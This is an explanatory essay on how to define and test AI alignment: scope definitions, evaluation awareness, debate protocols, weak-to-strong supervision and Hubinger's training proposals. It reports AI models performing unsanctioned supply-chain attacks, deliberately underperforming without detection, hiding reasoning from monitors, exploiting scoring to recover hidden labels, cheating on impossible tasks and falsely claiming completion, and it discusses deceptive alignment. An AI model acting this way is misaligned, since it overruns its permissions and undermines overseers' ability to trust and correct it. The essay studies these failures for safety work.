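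He then describes five stricter standards that he doesn't require.

| Standard | What it adds | Why he leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at all scales | Developers could safely go on to the most powerful agents possible | The first superintelligent systems can help with the later ones |
| Fully competitive safety | They could do so while keeping up with extremely incautious rivals | Safety needs to be cheap enough only for the competition that actually exists |
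| Permanent safety | People never lose control | It tries too hard to control the future |
| Near-term safety | People keep control for, say, the first few decades | Stabilising the world is a separate job from aligning a system |
| Complete alignment | The systems fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection | Access to the main benefits probably doesn't require it |

Carlsmith sets aside safety at all scales because people today are badly placed to plan for the most powerful systems possible. If superintelligent assistants try their hardest and can't find a safe way to go further, people wouldn't have found one alone. This argument requires assistants that sincerely help make their successors safe, and he includes that requirement in his standard.

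The traditional case for complete alignment assumes that a superintelligent system with long-term goals will escape any limits on its options, override any inner rule such as "don't lie", and prevent people from correcting it. A small error in its goals could then ruin the whole future. Carlsmith doesn't assume any of this, and he thinks external limits and inner rules can probably both contribute to safety. He also thinks developers shouldn't give up on being able to correct a system or shut it down.

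He concedes that his standard is "very much not enough" to prevent a later loss of control. A company might meet it when another company's rogue system is already loose, or might lack the power to influence its rivals. Garrabrant gives another reason to ask for more. He suspects that AI is early on a logistic curve, which starts slowly and then climbs steeply, so its abilities could jump quickly. Developers might then pass the stage where they were supposed to stop and ask for help.

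This is mainly a reason to state where a definition stops working and to check often whether systems have reached that point. Carlsmith's modest standard is compatible with both. Garrabrant also accepts that people may have to rely on systems that aren't robust to scale, provided they realise it and are careful not to push the systems too far.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A stronger model may also change what a test measures. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that people are testing it. Suppose an agent recognises a fraction a of its test runs and never oversteps in those. In the rest, and in real work, it oversteps at a rate q. The test then measures

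(1 − a) × q

Suppose an agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test and otherwise fails at rate q. After 3,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in tests is 0.1%. The bound on q is 0.2% if the agent recognises half of the tests and 1% if it recognises 90%. In the second case, the operator could bring the bound on q back to 0.1% with 30,000 runs without a failure, but no number of runs is enough for an agent that recognises every test.

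Nobody can directly measure a model's awareness of being tested, because it may recognise a test without writing that down. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the report released with the model in November 2026, describes more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. The commentary describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware, "including silently". In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what the alignment tests can establish about behaviour outside them.

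Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to detect misbehaviour too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people or programs are less able to detect misbehaviour by watching it, in this case mostly by reading its reasoning. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It could also deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence of what Astra can do, not of what it usually tries to do.

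### Two comparisons of the same models

OpenAI nevertheless concludes that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But in the simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) mentioned earlier, Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. An older model, GPT-5.5, completed none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

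AISI tested Astra before its public release and without its usual safeguards. Other AI models simulated every system that Astra dealt with, so nothing reached the real internet (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), each scenario was a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Most runs began with a summary of those attempts. A model wrote 100 such scenarios, and the researchers ran each one five times.

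The 29.2% covers only runs in which Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project. Creating a fake identity to approach that project would already be an overstep under the scope definition, so Astra's failure rate under that definition would be at least as high. Some runs also stalled because the model couldn't get through a simulated sign-up page before its budget ran out. A weaker model that tried just as often would complete fewer attacks, so some of the difference between Astra and Sol could be due to ability rather than willingness.

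Astra reached the final stage in 26 of 50 runs of the ten scenarios that had most often led it out of scope. With the explicit warning described earlier, that anything not listed as in scope was off limits, this fell to 4 of 49. That one sentence made a large difference, but the remaining rate, measured in scenarios chosen because they cause trouble, is still about 80 times the scope definition's tolerance.

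Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of the runs in those ten scenarios, which the older models never did. It always received the same automated reply to go on and use its best judgement, and it treated this as permission in 44% of runs. Version 8 handles this correctly because under it, only rules that people write before the run count as permission.

Evaluation awareness may have made Astra behave worse here, because it sometimes justified an attack by claiming the target was simulated. Some of its evidence was false. In one case it miscounted a 64-character code as 63 characters and called it a fake. It also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Souly and colleagues can't determine how much of the increase over Sol comes from this. Their tools sometimes missed Astra's remarks about simulation because it reasoned so differently from earlier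 models.

The two comparisons can both be right, because ordinary coding tasks seldom give an agent a reason to attack outsiders. The scope definition covers the operator's ordinary work, so OpenAI's result is closer to what she needs, while AISI's is a warning about tasks the agent can't finish within its permissions. But the number of flags also depends on the monitor. In a hypothetical case where the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags for the same amount of misbehaviour. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, so missed misbehaviour probably doesn't fully explain its lower count. OpenAI's finding about monitorability is still a reason to check the monitor on each new model before comparing counts.

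### Finding the clauses that depend on weakness

For each clause, an author can ask what an agent would have to be able to do to meet the wording while defeating its purpose. The next step is to name a test result that would show that a model can do it. For version 8, the list might look like this:

| Clause | What it assumes the agent cannot do | Result that would void it |
|---|---|---|
| The log records every action | Take control of the computer that keeps the log | The model takes over a well-defended test network within ten hours |
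| A clean test supports a claim | Tell test tasks from real ones | The model sorts them correctly more than 60% of the time |
| People judge which effects are foreseeable | Foresee effects that they can't | The model predicts the effects of edits to software better than the reviewers do |
| Agents use only the listed channels | Communicate without the operator noticing | Two copies exchange a message that her monitor misses |
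| The task must pass a check | Pass the check without doing the task | The model passes the check on an impossible task |

The last assumption already looks weak, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

A recent AISI test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy is relevant to the first row. AISI built the network without planting any route for an attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

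A two-hour limit would have stopped even that run. But the table allows ten hours, because AISI regards its results as a lower bound on what these models can do, and most companies' networks are probably easier to attack than one built to resist attack. By that standard, the log clause still holds for an agent based on Sol but not for one based on GPT-6.2 Astra. The Astra agent's operator could send the log to a separate computer that accepts new entries and no other commands. That computer might also have flaws, so she would have to list a new assumption.

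AISI tested the models without their safeguards, against a network with no human defenders, and a misconfigured router made the task easier than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The operator doesn't need such proof to drop a clause, because she no longer has good grounds for her assumption that an agent can't take over the computer that keeps her log.

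### Adding an expiry clause

Version 9 adds:

For each clause, the operator lists the abilities that would let an agent meet the clause while defeating its purpose, and names a test result that would show each ability. She may claim that an agent or group meets this definition only if every model in it has taken these tests without producing any of the named results. The claim expires after six months, or earlier if anyone reports such a result for one of those models or a weaker one, or if she changes a model or its tools. To renew the claim, she replaces any clause that no longer works and repeats the 3,000 runs.

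When a claim expires, the old evidence no longer supports relying on the agent, but this doesn't mean the agent is misaligned. After the Zero Energy test, the National Cyber Security Centre similarly told organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, according to Engadget.

The clause makes no exception for an operator who expects her assumptions to hold for longer. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The six-month limit is arbitrary and may be too generous, because AISI reports that the length of cyber tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months.

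A model could also defeat the expiry clause by deliberately failing the tests, as Astra did without being detected when OpenAI asked it to. Counting weaker models' results helps, since they are unlikely to all hide the same ability. The margin in the first row and the fixed date also help. None of these measures would reveal an ability that the newest model has but weaker models lack, if nobody has yet seen the newest model use it.

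The row on foreseeable effects will be the hardest to repair. An operator can move a log or write a better check, but once her agent understands her software better than any reviewer does, she will need a way to help reviewers judge effects they can't work out themselves.

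## Judging work that human evaluators cannot check

Many definitions of alignment depend on what an evaluator approves of. Version 9 of the scope definition does this for indirect effects, because people decide which ones were foreseeable. Such definitions work as long as somebody can catch the evaluator's mistakes. Once an agent can do things that no evaluator would notice, a definition based on approval mostly measures how convincing the agent is.

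Training an agent on its reviewers' approval can widen the gap between how good its work looks and how good it is. Suppose the agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 runs, and the reviewers notice 90 of them. If training removes those 90, the agent looks perfect but still makes the other 10. If some of the unnoticed mistakes also make its work look better, training may make them more frequent, and the reviewers' scores will go up.

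*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for work that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, while deciding what an experiment implies about a model's honesty is much harder to supervise. A definition of alignment can address such work by requiring that the evaluator be given help, by requiring that the evaluator be tested on questions that someone else can answer, or by applying only to tasks with an objective check.

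### Debate and obfuscated arguments

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first system traces through the function, and the opponent challenges a single step, a call to a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the company runs a different version, so the judge only has to check the version number.

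The debaters can narrow down a calculation in the same way. If it has 1,048,576 steps, they can reach a single step by halving it 20 times, with the opponent always choosing the half that contains the error. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with little computing power can in this way settle very hard problems, but they assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Without that assumption, a dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that nobody can find. Suppose the question is whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the number is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly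 one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If he guesses, he will probably pick a range where the claim is true, and lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments also emerged naturally in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

One earlier solution was to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, which gives up most of the savings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead give the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, makes claims, and Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities:

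1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that she is right. She gets a small initial reward if his estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. Together they imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one, Alice gains in proportion to the difference if she named the right direction, and loses if she named the wrong one. Bob's score is the opposite of hers.
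5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimate.

Alice now has to find the flaw in Bob's estimates. In the prime number example, Bob knows that one of the ten subclaims is false but not which one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice continues with a true one, he is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she hides a flaw among ten more subclaims, he is wrong by at most 1 point in the next round, so she can't gain much without knowing where the flaw is.

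The guarantee depends on how much a small doubt about the subclaims can affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, critics would have to overturn a quarter of those studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. In a 100-step proof where any error invalidates the proof, ρ is 100.

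Suppose Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim, and has a ρ-stable argument with d levels of subclaims. Her expected score against any estimator is then at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

If Alice is dishonest, some estimator that uses only moderately more computation than she does can hold her average score to at most

c/ρ^(d+1) + η

where c is the share of questions she answers correctly, and Bob can make η smaller by computing more. The second guarantee doesn't need stability, so an unstable argument can't help Alice cheat. But the protocol will also reject a correct argument if Alice can't find a stable version of it.

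I think the protocol will be practical only for fairly shallow arguments. Halving a calculation 20 times gives ρ = 2 and d = 20, so Alice can count on a reward of 1/2²¹, or about one two-millionth. Noise in training could easily hide such a small signal. Bob's computation also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the protocol to take less work than checking the full argument when ρ is much smaller than q, but that condition is hard to meet if q also has to be small.

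The theorem assumes that the human judgement in the last round is correct. Bowkis and colleagues reply that experts will still disagree about some subclaims, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Splitting up the question helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues also think existing protocols can't properly combine uncertain subclaims that might all be wrong for the same reason. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Bob estimate the subclaims jointly, which allows for shared reasons for error, but he may not know about them.

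The debate itself can do harm too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can be honest and follow the rules but still disclose information they shouldn't. For example, two systems arguing about an agent's log might quote a customer's medical records.

In theory, a developer can tell whether training has worked from Alice's average score, which falls below a known threshold if she can't support her answers. A more practical warning sign would be that judges do no better with a debate than without one on questions whose answers the developer already knows.

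### Recovering an answer that someone else knows

Sandwiching, proposed in 2021, tests oversight methods on tasks where the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. Non-experts use the method to judge or improve the model's work, and experts then grade the result. Suppose non-experts judge 60% of a model's medical answers correctly on their own and 78% with the method, while doctors judge 90% correctly. The method has closed 18 of the 30 percentage points between the groups, or 60% of the gap.

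Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with models. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. They then measured how much of the difference the large model had recovered, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

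PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

PGR stands for performance gap recovered. If the small model scores 60%, the large model scores 75% after learning from the small model's answers, and the large model scores 90% after learning from correct answers, PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one.

A strong model can outperform the weaker model that supervises it because it may already know how to do the task. A model that writes complicated code probably has some idea of whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels only have to bring out that knowledge. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between its supervisor's performance and what it could achieve when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues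 also trained it to be confident in its own predictions. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, the task most like ordinary alignment training.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why supervising a superhuman model may be harder than using a small model to supervise a large one. Large models are trained on a great deal of human writing, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than a small model's. The training data for today's models also includes many examples of people doing the same tasks well, but there may be no such examples for superhuman work.

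Later work confirms some of these worries. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that PGR fell steadily as the gap between teacher and student widened. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Yao, Yang and colleagues proved bounds on the student's error that depend on the teacher's error. They also warn that too much training can make the student rely too heavily on its teacher's labels.

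The most striking improvement came from AI agents. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. But another of their leading methods, tested on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, produced an improvement of half a point, which could have been noise.

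The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues had removed the correct labels from the agents' computers but let them submit predictions for scoring. The agents worked out the labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

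A student with a high PGR can also make too many errors to meet a strict definition. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 99.9%, a student with a PGR of 0.97 is wrong 1.3% of the time, which is 13 times the error rate the scope definition tolerates. The best warning sign is a PGR that falls as the student gets stronger or the task changes. PGR can be measured only when somebody has the correct answers, so a developer has to extrapolate from those tasks to superhuman work.

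### Tasks with an objective check

A definition can avoid relying on an evaluator's opinion by covering only work that a fixed test can score. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tried this with agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent looked for a way to train one undesirable behaviour out of a small model:

1. The agent reads earlier work and the other agents' results, then describes a training method in a short paper.
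2. A monitor checks that the code matches the paper and doesn't use test data or a stronger model's answers.
3. The code trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate program scores the model on three to five safety benchmarks and rejects it if its general abilities have clearly declined.
5. The agent starts again. Five agents work in parallel on each behaviour, for up to 48 hours.

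The score for each benchmark is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method closes. Chen and colleagues combined these with a geometric mean, so a method that closes 90% on one benchmark and 40% on another gets 60%, and a method that closes 90% on one and nothing on the other gets zero. These are the best results for each behaviour:

| Behaviour | What the model does | Gap closed |
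|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Treats demographic groups differently | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
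| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

For all ten behaviours, the leading method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen with the help of that benchmark then worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better than no training in almost all of the open-ended Petri audits.

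Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea for each behaviour, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each agent result is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

An early experiment was closer to production training. Claude Sonnet 5 created about 2,400 training examples for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on these examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5's work and the audit covered the same ten behaviours, so the result doesn't show that the two models were almost equally aligned overall.

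Chen and colleagues are only partly right to describe their check as an objective benchmark rather than a fallible human. Language models graded some of the answers, and people still had to decide that a benchmark for deception really measures deception. That decision is the kind of judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

They warn that letting agents do the rest of alignment research as well, including the final assessment of whether a new model is safe, could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Agents may make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under test what the test is about. Agents that share a model may also repeat each other's mistakes, so ten papers supporting the claim that a model is safe could all depend on one false assumption.

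In most sciences, someone eventually notices an error and corrects it. Bowkis and colleagues fear that, with alignment, a developer might release a dangerous model before that happens. They also cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. People can catch most of these errors now, but that will get harder as the work becomes more difficult.

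The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and Bowkis and colleagues don't deny that agents can improve a benchmark score. An author who chooses this approach must therefore name the tests and claim nothing beyond them. The approach has stopped working if scores keep rising on the named tests but not on hidden ones or in audits. When Chen and colleagues had agents work towards a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Cheating among the winning methods would also be a bad sign. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and none became a reported result.

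### Measured success across a gap in ability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a weaker model can successfully oversee a stronger one. They had many models play four games against each other and used Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, to compare skill in each game with general ability. In chess, a player rated 400 points higher than their opponent should score about 91%.

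They then considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. Shorter steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. With the best number of steps for each game, the estimated success rates across a gap of 400 points in general ability were:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side with the true answer | 51.7% |
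| Mafia | Find the secret opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious code in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate appears to have a much higher success rate than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. A better reason for optimism about Debate is that more capable models were better judges but not more persuasive debaters. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. The figures come from fitted curves and from models such as GPT-4o, which are now old, so the differences between the games matter more than the exact percentages. Engels and colleagues also found that success rates fall further as the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees grows.

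*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three studies in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges who talked to the adviser often went wrong because it obscured the evidence. A real adviser is probably right more than half the time, so the advantage of debate may be smaller in practice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate also helps a weak model grade a stronger model's answers for use in training.

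The benefit of debate seems to depend on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) found that debate helped people overcome their prior beliefs. Weaker language models did not benefit comparably in most settings, and some became less accurate. An operator who wants to save money by replacing human reviewers with a small model should test that model first.

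### Adding a judging clause

Version 10 uses a program where a rule can settle the matter, debate where people have to judge, and known answers to test the people. It adds:

A program decides whether a rule covers each action and flags every action that leaves something for another program or agent to use. One AI system then argues that the flagged action would foreseeably lead to an operation outside the permissions, and another argues that it would not. Both see only what the agent had seen when it acted, and neither uses the agent's model. Three reviewers, whom the operator names before the run, then judge each flagged action separately. They may test any claim on a copy of the software. An effect is foreseeable if they expect it after the debate. If they disagree or cannot tell what the action would lead to, it counts as outside the permissions. No reviewer judges more than 40 actions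 a day. In each test, the operator hides 60 oversteps invented by engineers among the real logs. She may not claim that the agent meets this definition if the program and reviewers miss any of them.

The debaters see only what the agent had seen because otherwise the accuser could blame the agent for effects it couldn't have predicted. They use a different model because the agent's own model might share the agent's blind spots. The rule about actions that nobody can explain takes its caution from prover-estimator debate, where an argument is rejected if it can't be distinguished from a bad one.

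The hidden oversteps work like sandwiching, since the engineers know answers that the reviewers have to find. Reviewers who miss 10% of oversteps would catch all 60 only 0.2% of the time. Reviewers who miss 1% would catch all 60 about 55% of the time. But if an agent oversteps in just over 0.1% of its runs, there is less than a 3% chance that those reviewers would catch all 60 and also find no real oversteps in the 3,000 runs. These calculations assume that the invented oversteps are as hard to spot as real ones.

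The daily limit is a guess. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired and starts approving everything, and finds that past some point, sending the reviewer more cases makes the system less safe. That result follows from the assumption about tiredness and isn't evidence about real people, but some limit seems sensible. If the program picks out 600 actions in 3,000 runs, each reviewer needs 17 working days to judge them and the 60 hidden ones.

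False alarms are a bigger practical problem. If the reviewers wrongly reject one run in a thousand, even a perfect agent will pass the 3,000-run test only 5% of the time. The operator can use the longer test that allows some failures, or write more precise permissions so that fewer actions need a debate.

| What the agent does | Version 9 | Version 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps two settings, and the accuser explains how this deletes the backups | Passes | Fails |
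| Swaps two settings, and nobody can work out the effect | Passes | Fails |
| Makes a useful repair that nobody can follow | Passes | Fails |
| Swaps two settings, and everyone wrongly thinks they understand the effect | Passes | Passes |

Getting the result in the second row means accepting the drawback in the third. The agent can reduce that drawback by making repairs that people can understand, although some good repairs may have no simple explanation.

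The last row is still a gap, and the hidden oversteps can't measure it, because they include only what the engineers thought of. Version 9 already requires the operator to test whether the agent's model predicts the effects of edits better than her reviewers do. In that test, she should now give the reviewers the same help they get when judging real runs. If the model still predicts better, the judging clause no longer works for that agent.

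## Judging a training proposal by outer alignment, inner alignment and competitiveness

An operator can use version 10 of the scope definition to judge an existing agent. A developer who is still choosing a training method has no agent to test, so she has to predict what kind of system a method will produce and whether anyone will pay for it.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asked four questions about each proposal:

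1. Outer alignment: if training produced a model that really was trying to optimise the training objective, would people like that model?
2. Inner alignment: how can the training procedure guarantee that the model will try to do that?
3. Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford this method without throwing the lead away?
4. Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the work that people want advanced AI for?

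Inner alignment needs its own question because training selects a model for its behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Hubinger uses a maze to explain this in the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*. A model that reaches the exit may have learned habits about when to turn left, or it may look at the whole maze and search for a route. If it searches, its goal may not be to reach the exit. Suppose every training maze has a green door at the exit. A model that looks for green doors will score perfectly in training, then go to the wrong place when another door is green.

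More varied mazes would expose that model, but they might not expose a deceptively aligned one, which represents the training objective and optimizes for it only as a means to some other goal.

The last two questions concern what is often called the alignment tax, the time and performance lost by making a system safe. Suppose a team is six months ahead of its rivals. A method that adds four months to training leaves it two months ahead, and one that adds eight months puts it two months behind. Another method might add no training time but produce a system that turns down 5% of legitimate work. Hubinger includes these questions because doing nothing is perfectly safe but doesn't help anyone. The idle agent that passed version 2 has the same problem.

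### Imitative amplification

In imitative amplification, a person answers questions with help from a model, and the developer trains the model to imitate the answers the two produce together. If the question is whether a change to the billing code is safe, the person might split it into three smaller questions, ask the model each one, and combine the replies. The model then learns to give the combined answer on its own. In the next round, the person can ask three harder questions, because the model can now answer alone what previously required a person and three calls to the model.

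If the model imitates perfectly and each person always asks three questions, its answer after ten rounds matches the one a tree of 29,524 people would reach by consulting one another. Hubinger adds a safety check. Whenever the model being imitated changes, the person and the model together inspect the new version for deception, using transparency tools, which show what a network is computing.

With unlimited training, the model would match an endless tree of people. Outer alignment therefore depends on whether that tree would give good answers, and so on who the people are and how they behave. Hubinger is fairly hopeful about this, because people would do all the optimising and a developer can control what they do.

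Inner alignment depends on catching deception as soon as it starts, since a deceptive model may learn to hide it. The overseer is always at least as strong as the models that the new model learned to imitate. But the new model could become stronger than those models by finding a more compact way to do the same work, and Hubinger thinks it has to find one for the method to be competitive. The efficiency that helps make the method competitive therefore weakens the case for inner alignment.

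He expects training to be competitive for work that consists mostly of thinking, but not for fine motor control. Performance depends on whether people can always break a hard task into easier ones. If some tasks need a sudden insight that no tree of people can reproduce, the method can't do them.

### Microscope AI

In microscope AI, a developer trains a model to predict some body of data and checks with transparency tools that it isn't optimising for anything. People then study what the model has learned and use that knowledge to make their own decisions, instead of building an agent. For example, a hospital might train a model to predict which patients recover, find out which warning signs it relies on, and teach them to doctors.

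| Question | Imitative amplification | Microscope AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Depends on the tree of people | Probably fails in the limit of perfect prediction |
| Inner alignment | Depends on detecting deception early | Depends on detecting any optimisation early |
| Training competitiveness | Likely for thinking, unlikely for motor control | Likely for the predictor, unknown for extracting its knowledge |
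| Performance competitiveness | Depends on whether hard tasks split into easy ones | Good for a few big decisions, poor for many small ones |

The proposal fails on outer alignment because of Christiano's argument that a perfect predictor might contain deceptive optimisers. Hubinger doesn't reject the proposal for this, because the argument concerns an ideal predictor that no computer could implement, and a practical approximation could be harmless. He worries more about whether prediction and optimisation can be separated. A model that can predict the best move for a chess player probably has to search for good moves itself.

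Microscope AI avoids many of the worst inner alignment problems by not using agents, but this means it can't do jobs that involve more decisions than people can make. Both proposals in this comparison need transparency tools good enough to catch a problem early, so improving those tools would help both.

The questions also help in judging a small change to a method. Suppose the developer rewards the model for answers that the person approves of, instead of training it to imitate the person. Approval may be a richer signal, since judging an idea is usually easier than having it, and the model could suggest things no person would have thought of. That might improve the answers to both competitiveness questions. But the model now gains by fooling the person, which makes the answers to both alignment questions worse.

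These are one researcher's judgements, and most of them depend on facts that nobody knew in 2020. The table is better for finding out what a proposal relies on than for ranking proposals.

### Training stories

Microscope AI can fail the outer alignment question and still be a reasonable plan, because nobody wants its model to optimise the training objective. Hubinger came to see this as a fault in the terms, which rest on the assumption that a developer should find an aligned objective and then build a model that optimises it. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (Turner, 2022) quotes him calling this fault "our biggest mistake in formulating that terminology".

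In 2021, Hubinger proposed that developers write a training story instead. Its training goal describes how the desired model would work internally, and its training rationale explains why training would produce that model rather than another. For microscope AI, the goal is a predictor that doesn't search for ways to achieve anything, and the rationale is that the developer checks for such a search and stops training if she finds one. Outer and inner alignment describe one kind of training story, in which the goal is a model that optimises its training objective. The developer still assesses competitiveness, both of the model she wants and of the training that should produce it.

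A developer of the billing agent might write this goal: "Before each operation, the model finds the rule that covers it, and stops if there is none." The rationale must then include some reason to expect this model rather than one that predicts whether a reviewer would object. If reviewers notice every overstep in training, both models get the same rewards. One such reason would be training runs in which engineers plant an opportunity for an overstep that reviewers would miss, and penalise the overstep themselves.

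Writing a training story can also show that a proposal has no clear goal. Hubinger's first proposal trains agents in an environment that rewards honesty and cooperation. He worried that the agents might cooperate with each other but not with people, or follow instructions only to gain resources. The proposal doesn't describe what would happen inside a model that cooperated for the right reasons, so a developer can't tell what training has to rule out.

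Nobody can yet describe the inside of a large model precisely enough to complete such a story. Even a plausible story may be wrong, so the developer still has to test the resulting model.

### One robot under three definitions

Researchers also use "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" in different senses. Turner describes a trainer who watches a robot through one-way glass and presses a reward button when it reaches the gold coin at the end of a maze. Suppose the robot learns to reliably go for gold coins. It could also earn rewards by covering the glass with a screen that shows a fake video, but it doesn't, because its goal is to get coins.

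Hubinger has used the first two senses in this table at different times, and Turner attributes the third to Daniel Ziegler. The verdicts are inferences from the wording.

| Outer alignment | Inner alignment | Outer verdict | Inner verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model that is optimal under the objective, given unlimited data, is aligned | The model pursues that objective | No, since faking the video is also optimal | No, since it wants coins and not rewards |
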